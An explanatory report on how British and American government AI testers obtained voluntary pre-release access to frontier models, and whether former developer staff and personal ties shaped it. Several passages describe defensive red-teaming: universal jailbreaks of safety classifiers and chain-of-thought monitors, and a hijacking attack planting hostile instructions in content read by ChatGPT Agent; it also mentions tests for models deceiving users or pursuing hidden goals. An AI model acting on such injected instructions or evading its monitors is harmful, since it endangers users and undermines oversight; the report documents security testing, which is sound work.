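# Personal Ties and Voluntary Pre-Release Access to AI Models for Government Testers

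## What pre-release access is and who controls it

Pre-release access is permission for an outside body to test an AI model before customers can use it. The permission comes from the model's developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Since 2023 the British and American governments have each run a small organisation that asks for this permission and often gets it. No law in either country requires a developer to agree. Many senior people at the two organisations used to work for the developers whose models they now test, so access may depend partly on people who already knew and trusted one another.

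### Between training and release

A developer first trains a model on a very large body of text and other data, which produces a set of numbers called the model weights. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model and alter it. Before release, the developer trains the model further to refuse dangerous requests, adds filters that check what users type and what the model returns, and sets up monitoring. These layers together are the safeguards. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-funded report from the British defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes the model from the system customers use, because the same weights can be used in many products with different filters and different risks.

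During this period, the developer's staff test the model for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a chemical weapon or a cyberattack. Outside testers also work on the model in this period, typically using a checkpoint, a snapshot of the model at one stage of its development. Hurel and colleagues also describe tests of whether a model deceives its users or pursues its own goals, whether its safeguards hold under attack, and how much it helps real people carry out a harmful task.

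Testing only after release would be simpler, but it comes too late to prevent harm. Filters on the public version also hide what the underlying model can do, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, and limits on the number of requests can leave a tester with too few results for sound statistics. Relying on the developer's own tests has a different weakness. When the British government set up its institute, its science ministry, DSIT, complained in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that nobody outside the companies could verify the results.

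### What each form of access shows a tester

Charnock and colleagues sort outside access by how far into the model a tester can go, how much the developer discloses about it, and how long the test lasts. They describe the depth of access with terms from software testing. A tester with black-box access sees only the model's inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, and white-box access includes all of them.

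Testers usually connect to the model remotely, sending requests and reading the answers while the model stays on the developer's servers. This is enough to find many dangerous abilities and many jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get past the safeguards. It gives much weaker evidence that a danger is absent, because no tester can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. For example, if a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in a thousand tries, a hundred tries have only about a 10 percent chance of producing it, and a tester needs roughly three thousand for a 95 percent chance. A developer can shorten the search by showing the tester log-probabilities, which measure how likely the model is to produce each next word. The tester can use them to calculate the chance of a given answer directly. Access that includes log-probabilities counts as grey-box access.

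When the public version of a model fails to explain how to grow a pathogen, a tester cannot easily tell whether it lacks the knowledge or is refusing to answer. A version without safeguards resolves this doubt. Researchers call it "helpful-only" because the developer has left out the training that produces refusals. A tester can use it to estimate the worst that someone could do after breaking the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues still class this as black-box access because the tester cannot see the model's internals. Sharing this version is risky, since a malicious tester could use it to help with a cyberattack.

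Seeing a developer's internal monitoring helps testers assess its safeguards. Developers run classifiers, which are smaller programs that score requests and answers for danger. They also run monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Testers who can see the classifiers' scores learn how close an attack came to getting past them and can adjust the next attempt. OpenAI and Anthropic have both given the British and American testers several versions of their classifiers, along with scores, design details and lists of known weaknesses, according to Charnock and colleagues. By July 2026 the British testers were also red-teaming the monitors that developers use internally, which means attacking them on purpose to find weaknesses before others do, as the AI Security Institute reported on its blog.

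Access to the model's weights would reveal the most. A tester who can work on the weights can trace what happens inside the model as it answers, change it, and retrain it in ways that bring out hidden abilities. Some dangerous behaviour escapes every test that relies only on questions and answers, but white-box methods, which use this deeper access, have found it in models whose weights are public. Developers have the most reason to refuse access to the weights, because anyone who steals them has the whole product. As a compromise, the tester can use white-box tools through a controlled connection or on the developer's premises, while the weights stay with the developer. Charnock and colleagues concluded from public information in January 2026 that no outside tester had yet tried white-box access on a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private.

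The information a developer shares with the tester also matters. The developer might disclose which dangerous topics the training data covered, or provide full reports of its own tests. Sometimes it shares much less, as when OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that tests models, only an assurance that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results.

### How much time a test needs

The European Union's code of practice for AI developers treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but testers have often had much less. Charnock and colleagues report that the British testers and the private evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. They found no developer that had given outsiders more than 20 business days.

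In one to three weeks, a tester can run existing question sets and familiar attacks, and will usually find the obvious weaknesses. The tester seldom has time to design a new test, build the software that lets a model act on its own over many steps, or repeat a failed run. Deeper access does not fully make up for a short deadline, because it takes time to use. Log-probabilities are a partial exception, since they reduce the number of runs needed. A longer test takes more of the developer's staff time and may delay the release. The developer may also change the model so much during the test that the results apply to a version nobody will use.

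Developers also have commercial and secrecy reasons to limit access. Researchers have worked out details of a closed model's architecture from log-probabilities alone, and testers who work with several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Hurel and colleagues add that hostile states could exploit a tester's access, and they observe that developers have restricted access because of such fears. Charnock and colleagues, however, think developers could already offer grey-box access and substantial information without serious danger, given ordinary precautions such as confidentiality agreements and temporary accounts. Access can range from a few days of remote questions to something close to an insider's view, and the developer decides how much to give.

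### The two government testers

Both government bodies have changed their names, one of them twice. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) covers the early history, and official documents cover the rest.

- **April 2023:** The British government announces a Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million. In September it becomes the Frontier AI Taskforce.
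- **November 2023:** The taskforce turns into the AI Safety Institute. The United States announces an AI Safety Institute of its own, which it places inside NIST, the standards agency of the Commerce Department.
- **February 2025:** Britain renames its body the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Kyle (2025), told Parliament that the new name better reflected its focus on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime.
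- **June 2025:** The American body becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. NIST (2025) described it as industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI systems.
- **Autumn 2026:** CAISI becomes CAISSI. The description in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is nearly word for word the one from 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

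The short names "UK institute" and "US center" cover all of these.

The two differ greatly in size. The AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Its parent ministry said in its July 2026 annual report that the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models (DSIT, 2026). The comparable figures for the US center are older. Araujo and colleagues put its funding at $10 million for 2024/2025 and its staff at around a dozen. The center may have grown since, but ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) still called it "tiny" in November 2026 and noted that it had no permanent leader.

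Neither body can compel a developer to hand over a model. The British government set up its institute without that power. DSIT stated in the founding paper that the institute was not a regulator, would not be responsible for release decisions, and would set up voluntary channels for sharing information. Three years later, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) wrote in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute still had no legal power to require access and relied on developers' goodwill, and that changing this would require legislation.

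In the United States, the center works through voluntary agreements. An executive order of June 2026 also asked for a voluntary framework for early government access to models, according to the committee transcript in Tech Policy Press' *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*. Two months later, the US Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) was still urging the administration to work with Congress on a statutory framework.

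A power to test would still be different from a power to stop a release. A member of Parliament asked what the British government could do if the institute judged that a model might seriously help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. The minister's written reply, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), cited the general policy of regulating AI at the point of use. The question became less hypothetical in June 2026, when a member of the House of Lords complained that the institute had found ways around the safeguards of two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable 5, before their launch, and that Anthropic had released them anyway. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models before launch.

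### Three grounds for access

If no law requires access, a developer needs another reason to grant it, and a personal tie may be one. A personal tie here is an acquaintance between a government tester and a developer's employee that began before the testing, usually at a shared workplace. Such ties are plausible at the UK institute because several of its leaders came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A tester who is a former colleague may know whom to call, and that employee may already have a view on whether the tester can keep a secret. Trust can also develop during the testing between people with no shared past, but that is a working relationship and not evidence of an earlier tie.

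Developers also have reasons to grant access that don't depend on friendship. An outside tester may find a flaw before criminals do, and a favourable result carries more weight with customers and governments than the company's word. Government testers can also offer knowledge of weapons and other secret matters that private firms mostly lack, which DSIT gave as a reason for having a state institute. Araujo and colleagues think it likely that government status has helped the institutes negotiate access, because companies that refuse a voluntary request risk stronger enforcement later. This is a plausible judgement about incentives, not a finding about any particular negotiation.

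A legal access right is a legal power to require access, with a penalty for refusal. The European Union has given itself such powers, but Britain and the United States have not given them to their testers. Even without such a law, developers may grant access to keep one from being passed. In that case, access still depends on the developer's interest, even though the prospect of legislation created that interest.

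All three grounds can operate at once, which makes it hard to measure how much each contributes. A developer might want the government's knowledge of biological weapons, hope to avoid regulation, and employ a head of safety who once shared an office with the government's chief tester. If it grants access, the personal tie may have decided the matter, sped it up by a week, or made no difference, and the grant alone doesn't show which. The depth of access may be more informative. A company might give any competent government body a remote connection, but hesitate to share a version without safeguards unless it trusts the particular people who will use it. This is only an inference from what a developer stands to lose. Firmer evidence would have to come from cases where one ground changed while the others stayed roughly the same, such as when a well-connected tester left but the developer's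 commercial and political interests did not change.

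## How the first promises of access were made

The British government got its first promise of access before it had a team of testers. On 24 May 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic at 10 Downing Street. The taskforce that later became the UK institute was about a month old and had no chair. It built its technical team that summer and autumn, while officials were still working out what the three chief executives had promised.

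### The Downing Street meeting

TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives the fullest account of the meeting. The meeting began with polite talk about the British economy, and then Sunak surprised his visitors by asking about the risks of AI. He invited them to an AI safety summit that November. According to TIME, each also agreed to let the government test his company's latest models before release, an agreement no other country had yet secured.

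The joint statement published that day, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), does not mention access to models. It records that the chief executives agreed to work closely with the taskforce, and it lists voluntary safety measures among the topics they discussed. Perhaps the four men agreed to something that nobody was ready to publish, or the promise may have been worked out during the 19 days before Sunak announced it. TIME's report that the government negotiated the wording with the developers is consistent with both possibilities.

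### "Early or priority access"

On 12 June, Sunak (2023) announced in *PM London Tech Week speech* that the three companies would give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". The word "or" gave the companies wide latitude, because early access suggests a model that customers cannot use yet, while priority access could mean a place at the front of the queue for a model already on sale. Sunak did not mention how deep the access would go, how long a test could last, or what would happen if a tester found something dangerous.

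It wasn't clear who would do the testing. Tech Monitor understood the promise as an offer to British researchers, with some of the work going to academic institutions. It asked all three developers how the access would work, but only Anthropic replied, with a sentence of support and no details. A week after the speech, it was still unclear what the companies had pledged to share, according to The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023).

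Officials did not know what the government had obtained either. TIME describes a small team inside Downing Street trying to work it out. The developers might hand over the model weights, or let the government run their models on its own secure hardware, where testers could ask about nuclear secrets or the details of bioweapons. Or they might provide only a link to a model on their own computers, where their staff could watch the tests.

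### The request for model weights

The government asked for the weights, the deepest form of access, which would also have let its testers work where no developer was watching.

The developers would not consider giving a government their models' weights. TIME reports that they feared other governments, including undemocratic ones, would then ask for the weights too, and that they also feared theft. The companies had spent millions of dollars protecting their models from hostile actors, and a copy on government computers would have given thieves a second target.

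The argument seems to have lasted longer than TIME suggests. TIME reported that relations grew strained in the weeks after the June speech, and that it "quickly became clear" the government could manage without the weights. But the Financial Times was still reporting negotiations at the end of September. Bloomberg Law's *UK Seeks Greater Access to AI Companies’ Technology* (2023), a summary of that report, said officials were seeking to examine the models' internal operations. A second summary, Neowin's *UK government wants firms to explain the inner workings of their AIs*, listed the weights among the things they wanted to inspect.

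By 8 November the government had changed its position. That day Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, told Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the government was not asking for the weights "at this stage" because its tests did not need them (*Oral evidence*, 2023). He said testers should have at least the kind of access that the public would get. Chatbot access was therefore enough to test a model that a company planned to offer only as a chatbot, but if the company planned to publish the weights or let customers retrain the model, the government should test it in that form too.

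This works well for estimating what an ordinary customer could do, but less well for estimating what a thief could do with copied weights, or for assessing a model that contains dangerous information but has only been trained to withhold it. Clifford presented the principle as a minimum and expected many companies to think it did not go far enough.

The institute also had practical reasons to give way. As late as January 2025, according to TIME, it lacked the infrastructure and expertise to study the weights of an advanced model. Officials privately conceded that the request had been a mistake and decided that staying on good terms with the developers mattered more than getting the weights. But Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that it would "ask again, more intensely" if it needed them. He said that, given the institute's level of access, some of the experiments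 needed to gain more confidence that a danger is absent could be done only at the developers.

### The compromise on logs and secrets

Because the models stayed on the developers' computers, the government had to worry about who could see the tests. A company that knew the questions could train its model to answer just those questions safely, leaving the dangerous ability in place. TIME reports that some researchers feared this.

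Under the compromise, the developers agreed to keep no logs of the institute's tests on their servers and not to make individual testers identify themselves. In return, the testers would not type classified information into the models.

Clifford described the first part of this arrangement to MPs in slightly different terms. When one asked whether a model might learn from the government's questions and pass the knowledge on to someone dangerous, he replied that the agreements provided for "logging-free access", under which the developer would not use the testers' inputs in any future version of the model. That could be a narrower promise than the one TIME describes, because a company can store a conversation without training on it. Clifford declined to go into detail, and the difference may only reflect loose wording in a live hearing.

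A remote tester has no obvious way to check that the developer is keeping no logs, so the government had to rely on the developer's word. The developers also took a risk, because they were letting people whose names they might not know ask about weapons and cyberattacks without the records that would normally reveal misuse. A developer that doesn't ask who the testers are is trusting the institution that employs them rather than particular testers, although it may have come to trust the institution because of somebody it knew there.

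Because of the ban on classified material, the testers had to check for some dangers indirectly. Irving gave the example of asking about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one, arguing that a model that can design an advanced experiment with the first can do the same with the second. The method suits general skills, such as planning an experiment or solving a laboratory problem. It is less useful for finding out whether a model knows a particular secret, one of the things officials had hoped to test on secure government hardware. Government experts could still use what they knew to choose the substitute questions and judge the answers.

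### What the companies agreed to at Bletchley

The Bletchley Park summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the second day Sunak chaired a session on testing with allied governments and nine companies, including Meta, Microsoft, the French developer Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI. China attended the summit but not this session. Clifford explained to MPs that the session concerned intrusive testing by countries with a history of security cooperation, and that Chinese and Western developers served separate markets.

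Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, announced a "landmark agreement" to work together on testing new models before release, and welcomed the companies' agreement to deepen Britain's "privileged access" to their models. He called the agreement "historic" in the UK government's press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, went further on 13 December, when she told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the companies had voluntarily signed up to allow testing before deployment (*Oral evidence*, 2023).

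The published text, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is much weaker. It is a chair's statement, which is the host's summary of a discussion. The participants "recognised the importance" of governments and developers collaborating on testing. They acknowledged that models should be tested for dangerous abilities before and after release. But no company promised to hand over a model, and the word "access" does not appear. The statement sets no minimum time for a test and no consequence for a bad result.

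The statement also gives the British government no particular claim to test a model made in California. In it, the governments recognised a role in seeing that outsiders evaluate models "developed within their countries", but OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, and Google DeepMind, though based in London, belongs to an American one. The statement preserves the responsibilities of countries where people use the models, but to test American models before release, Britain depended on the June promise and on whatever it could negotiate with each company.

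UKTN reported the agreement that day in *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak*, but could not establish whether it was voluntary or binding. Clifford settled the question six days later when he admitted to MPs that the companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". He also told them that the companies had agreed to provide access for testing, which goes beyond the published wording. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had already warned in the British government's own press release that voluntary commitments would not mean much without more accountability.

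The companies' public statements were equally careful. None of the company leaders quoted in the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* mentioned giving the institute access. Altman and Amodei said they looked forward to working with it, and Meta's Nick Clegg spoke of developing ways to evaluate models.

Donelan defended the voluntary route as faster than legislation, since the next models were due within six months and passing a law took about a year. But Clifford's evidence suggests that competition would weaken voluntary promises. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 after finishing it in the summer of 2022, when it had no serious rival in chatbots. Once competitors were in the market, each extra month of testing would cost a developer money. A company would therefore have the most reason to abandon its promise just when the government wanted to rely on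 it.

### From the public promise to actual testing

The actual terms were in separate access agreements, which the government was negotiating with the three developers from the Downing Street meeting. Clifford called these "very complex documents" and attributed the complexity to commercial secrets, intellectual property and security. He referred both to terms already in place and to agreements still under negotiation, so the agreements were probably partly finished in early November.

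Some testing went ahead anyway. Anthropic's *Thoughts on the US Executive Order, G7 Code of Conduct* (2023), published three days after the summit, reported that the institute's experts were already privately testing models from several developers, including its own. Anthropic called this the most technically sophisticated work it had done with a government. Donelan told MPs in December that the institute had evaluated some earlier models, but none of the next generation because those models were not ready. The institute had shown in 2023 that it could get access to some models, but the promise to open up new ones before release was still largely untested.

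In February 2024, the companies still wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if the institute found a fault, according to a Financial Times report relayed in *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'* (Gale, 2024). A dispute arose later that year over whether the developers had kept their promises.

### Who did the negotiating

None of the people known to have represented the government when developers first agreed to give access were former colleagues of the developers' staff. If such ties had created the access, some of them should have been.

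| Person | Part in the bargain | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Rishi Sunak | Met the chief executives in May, announced the promise in June, chaired the testing session in November | 14 years in finance before politics |
| Liam Booth-Smith | Observed the May meeting | Sunak's chief of staff |
| Ian Hogarth | Chaired the taskforce from 12 June | Technology investor |
| Matt Clifford | Represented Sunak for the summit | Head of a company that invests in start-ups |
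| Jonathan Black | Represented Sunak for the summit | Civil servant on leave at a university |

Letters from the body that vets the jobs that ministers and senior officials take after leaving office help to rule out some earlier ties. According to the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Advice Letter* (2025) on Sunak, the prime minister met Amodei at the May round table but had no one-to-one meetings with Anthropic while in office. The committee's *Advice Letter* (2025) on Booth-Smith records that the chief of staff said nothing at that meeting and had no other contact with the company. Each man gave his own account, and the Cabinet Office supported both. The letters cover only Anthropic, so they do not show how well Sunak or the unnamed advisers in the room knew people at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

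Hogarth comes closest to being an exception. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025) lists investments in Anthropic and three smaller AI companies that fell within the taskforce's work, but no past job at a developer. Hogarth sold the Anthropic shares at their June 2023 value to avoid profiting from anything that happened after the appointment. An investor may well know a company's founders, which could have helped in later talks. But Hogarth became chair on the day Sunak announced the promise, and a stake in Anthropic would not explain why OpenAI and Google DeepMind made the same promise.

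Several of these people's current ties to a developer came afterwards. Sunak became a paid adviser to Anthropic in 2025, and Booth-Smith took a post there the same year. The Stack reported that Clifford joined in 2026 to lead Anthropic's work with governments outside North America. These moves could raise the suspicion that the men had favoured a future employer. The advisory committee found no suggestion that Sunak had acted in office with the job in mind, and noted that Booth-Smith had answered an advertisement. Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, objected in the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) that Clifford was keeping a second post as head of a public research funder.

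At least on the public record, the claim that former colleagues created the access is therefore wrong about the first promise. Three rival companies made the same promise to a prime minister who was offering them a place at an international summit and whose government was still deciding how to regulate them. The dispute over model weights also counts against the claim. All three companies refused to share the weights, and the dispute ended when officials decided they could run their tests without them.

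Former colleagues could have mattered more in the months that followed. Emran Mian, the senior official who gave evidence beside Clifford, told MPs that the government had spent those months hiring experts from universities and industry, and that people at the companies wanted to join. Donelan remarked in December that, by some accounts, everyone who understood the most advanced models would fit into one train carriage. In a field that small, some of the recruits probably knew the developers' staff, and they arrived while the two sides were still settling the terms on logs and access. Neither Clifford nor TIME named the people who worked out those terms, so it is plausible but undocumented that acquaintances helped at that stage.

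## What former developer employees bring to the testing

When Ian Hogarth arrived in June 2023 to chair the British taskforce, the science ministry employed one AI researcher. Eleven months later the UK institute had more than 30, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). Some of the most senior had come from the companies whose models they would test. A former employee knows how a developer works and knows people there, and either could help a tester. Only knowing people there is a personal tie, though, and an outsider can rarely tell which of the two helped.

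### The people who moved

Jade Leung led OpenAI's governance team until October 2023. Perrigo reported in TIME in 2024 that she took a big pay cut to join the institute, where she recruited staff and oversaw tests of whether a model could help with cyber, biological or chemical attacks. By May 2024 she was its chief technology officer. In August 2025 she also became the prime minister's AI adviser, reporting directly to him (*Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser*). She left both jobs at the end of September 2026 because of personal circumstances. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) lists her current government posts as vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, a newer body than the 2023 taskforce that became the institute.

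Geoffrey Irving has worked for two of the three developers that made the June 2023 promise. He led research teams at OpenAI and then at DeepMind before joining the institute in April 2024, first as a research director and later as chief scientist. He has since founded Resolution, a research organisation originally called Sequent, with members of the institute's alignment team, who study how to make AI systems behave as intended. Its launch announcement, *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, still gave his institute title, but by November 2026 the AI Security Institute no longer listed him among its leaders.

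Pawan Mudigonda was a research scientist at Google DeepMind and worked on AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to devise algorithms. Mudigonda is now one of the institute's two research directors and is the only one of these three who still helps run its research day to day.

Former developer staff have shaped the institute's science but have not run the institute. Of its last three directors, the first, Oliver Ilott, came from government. His replacement, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Henry de Zoete, a government adviser and technology founder, took over in August 2026, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that many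 other staff turned down multimillion-dollar pay at AI companies for a government salary of at most £145,000.

### The safeguards testing of 2025

The fullest public account of testers and developers working together covers the spring and summer of 2025. The testers wanted to know whether someone could get a model to help with a biological weapon despite its safeguards, or hijack a model that acts on a user's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), both published on 12 September, describe the access the companies gave the testers and what the testers did with it.

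The UK institute began attacking OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in May. OpenAI gave the testers unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, helpful-only models, and its internal rules on what counts as biological misuse. They could also read the chain of thought of OpenAI's safety monitors, which helped them see where a monitor's reasoning went wrong. OpenAI switched off some protections so the testers could attack one part of the system at a time. It also disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts, which would have banned the testers partway through their work.

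The testers were looking for universal jailbreaks, methods that defeat the safeguards on a range of dangerous questions. They would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and they would attack again. The two sides met about once a week through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The testing lasted about three months, much longer than the several weeks that *Early lessons*, the institute's earlier guide to its methods, allowed for its most thorough kind of test.

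The testing produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Some led OpenAI to change the product, and others led it to change how it enforced its policies. OpenAI also retrained parts of its classifiers. The testers also found configuration mistakes that let harmful material into or out of the product without triggering moderation. The institute judged the safeguards much stronger by the end. A universal attack still worked, but developing one took sophisticated methods and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned real attackers before they finished.

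OpenAI gave the US center early access to ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer and visit websites for its user. This access helped the center's team understand how the system was built. The team later attacked the released version and found two new security flaws. The center first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. Then the team combined them with a hijacking attack, which plants hostile instructions in material that the agent reads. The combined attack succeeded about half the time. Under certain conditions, it would have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The center told OpenAI at once, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

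The 50 percent figure comes from a demonstration by experts, so it does not measure how often ordinary criminals would have succeeded. Because the attack was on a product already in use, pre-release access accounts for only part of the summer's most striking result.

Anthropic gave both government bodies access to its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters meant to detect jailbreaks of its Claude models. They tested several versions on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before and after release. The testers could start with an unprotected model and refine an attack as Anthropic added safeguards. They found several ways of disguising dangerous requests so that the classifiers missed them, and they built software that automatically turned weak attacks into strong ones. One universal jailbreak revealed such a general weakness that Anthropic redesigned its safeguards instead of just blocking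 that one attack. At critical moments, Anthropic and the testers were in touch every day. Anthropic published no success rates or repair times to compare with OpenAI's.

Nearly all of this comes from organisations with a reason to describe the work favourably. The UK AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirmed that both companies had given it non-public tools and details of their safeguards. NIST credited the US center's research with concrete security improvements. Outside reporting adds little. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* drew mainly on the companies' posts, and wrongly said it was OpenAI's engineers who at first believed the flaws were harmless. It also reported that the companies had shared training data, but neither company lists training data among the things it shared,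 and The New York Times wrote in 2026 that the UK institute's researchers get no information about how the top models are trained.

### Knowing what to ask for

Outsiders can ask a developer only for things they know about. A former employee may know that the company keeps a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, which team maintains it, and how much work it would take to share. Irving illustrated this kind of knowledge in a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*, when he described training at a leading developer as the work of hundreds of people in many sub-teams who constantly add data, while a researcher looks through a spreadsheet of samples to check progress. A tester who expects training to be this messy will ask better questions than one who imagines a single orderly procedure.

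To show that inside knowledge improved access, a historian would want to compare the government's requests before and after a former employee joined. The dispute over model weights comes close to allowing that comparison. The government was reportedly still pressing the developers in late September 2023, Leung joined from OpenAI in October, and the government had dropped its request by 8 November.

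No source connects the change with Leung, whose inside knowledge of OpenAI could have helped the government decide what to ask for. The government was hiring other experts in the same months, and the developers' flat refusal was reason enough to drop the request.

By 2025 the testers were getting much more specific access than the "early or priority access" in Sunak's speech. A former insider might well think of requesting permission to read a monitor's chain of thought, but neither side has disclosed who proposed it, and the institute has another way of learning what to ask for. Irving told The Cognitive Revolution that one of its teams experiments on open models, whose weights anyone can download, to find out how much access a tester needs to catch a given problem. The institute uses the results in its talks with developers, and they sometimes lead to more access. So far, Irving said, working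 with the weights helps somewhat but is not clearly better than reading a model's chain of thought very carefully. If that holds, the government gave up less in 2023 than it seemed to at the time, at least for this purpose.

Inside knowledge also goes out of date. Irving had left DeepMind by the spring of 2024, so he had no experience, as an employee, of the defences that OpenAI and Anthropic were building a year later. A general sense of how such companies work lasts longer, and a government can get it by hiring former employees of any of them, whether or not they still have friends there.

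### Being trusted with secrets

A tester who leaked a helpful-only model or a list of known weaknesses could do serious damage. Someone who spent years at a developer without leaking anything has a record that a stranger lacks, and former colleagues can vouch for it.

If personal ties mattered, developers might restrict their most sensitive material to particular people, or give more of it to teams that include their own former staff. Anthropic comes closest to saying that such ties matter. It gave "trusted government red-teamers" details of its safeguards, including known vulnerabilities. But it did not explain why it trusted them, and "trusted" may only be a courtesy. The developers agreed in 2023 to let testers stay anonymous, which suggests that they trusted the institution rather than particular people.

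Having worked for one developer could count against a tester at another. Anthropic or Google may not want a former OpenAI employee studying their defences, though the same background reassures OpenAI. This is a guess about motives, and there is little sign of such a worry in 2025. None of the three people above appears to have worked for Anthropic, yet Anthropic gave the testers roughly as much access as OpenAI did.

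People with no shared history can also earn trust by behaving well. Irving told The Cognitive Revolution that when the institute breaks a model's safeguards, it tells the developer before publishing anything, which leaves time to fix the problem. In the same interview he declined to say exactly what access the institute had or how long developers gave it for a test. Developers can see this discretion, and each test that ends without a leak should make the next one easier to approve, whoever carries it out.

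### Reaching the person who can decide

Before outsiders can use an unreleased model, someone at the developer has to approve the access, and engineers have to stop other work to set it up. A tester who used to work there knows whom to call, and that person will probably answer.

Irving has the best-documented tie of this kind. At OpenAI he worked with Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, and they co-wrote an early paper on making AI systems safer by having them debate each other. Irving told The Cognitive Revolution that he got many of his early ideas about safety from Amodei and from Paul Christiano, who later joined the US center. So the UK institute's chief scientist could presumably have contacted the chief executive of a company whose models the institute was testing.

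Whether Irving ever did so is unknown, but the institute did not need him to start working with Anthropic. The company reported in November 2023 that the institute's experts were already testing its models, and Irving joined in April 2024. He explained in *Why I joined AISI* that he then spent most of his time not on evaluations but on research into safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. He advised on the testing, but others ran it.

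Leung had a more direct part in the tests and had previously worked at OpenAI. But the government could already reach OpenAI's leadership. Sam Altman had met the prime minister in Downing Street about five months before she joined. From August 2025 she advised the prime minister, and someone in that job can expect developers to return a call even if they have never met.

Emails, call logs, or a developer's account of how a stalled request got moving would show whether personal ties helped testers get access. None of these is public. If ties did help, they probably helped well below the level of the chief executives, where an engineer decides whether to build a special version of a model this week or next month. A friendly message could affect that decision, and outsiders are least likely to hear about contacts at that level.

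### Sharing a view of the risks

Before a test can begin, the developer and the government testers have to agree on what is worth testing. A developer that thinks AI-designed weapons are a fantasy will resent the time its engineers spend on the subject. People who have worked on AI safety together can skip much of the argument over what to test, and a developer may be more willing to treat a bad result from them as help rather than an attack.

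The first-hand evidence is better on this point than on the other three. Irving wrote that he joined because he feared that safety work was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself. He thought most people at the developers meant well, but that market forces constantly pushed them to put speed ahead of caution. Leung gave a similar reason, telling Perrigo that a public body outside the companies that build AI should decide how to govern it. Both took the developers' fears seriously but didn't trust the developers to act on them alone, which is probably a useful attitude for a tester.

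Irving told The Cognitive Revolution that national security officials usually accept that the risks are real, but have many others that are "on fire right now". Some of the institute's partners dispute that people could lose control of AI, and the institute has to persuade them with evidence. Safety staff at OpenAI or Anthropic presumably need less persuading.

Developers have also supported the institute's research. OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund run by the institute's alignment team (OpenAI, *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*). Google DeepMind agreed to work with the institute on basic safety and security research (Isaac and Larter, 2025, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*). These arrangements suggest that the two sides agree about which problems matter. Neither commits the developer to providing pre-release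 access, and a company can fund outside research partly to improve its image.

People can also come to share a view without having worked together. Leung's opinions were in print before the institute existed. GovAI, the research organisation she helped to found, features *Frontier AI Regulation* and *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, both from 2023, on its page *Jade Leung*. Anyone could read them and be persuaded. Many developers have since published policies on the dangers they intend to watch for, so a tester who knows nobody at a company can start from its list.

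### Acquaintance or useful results

The detailed accounts of the access developers gave in summer 2025 come from OpenAI and Anthropic. Irving had come to the institute from Google DeepMind, so if past employment explained how much access a developer gave, Google DeepMind should have been especially generous. Google may have given similar access without publicising it, so the accounts do not refute that explanation, but they do not support it either.

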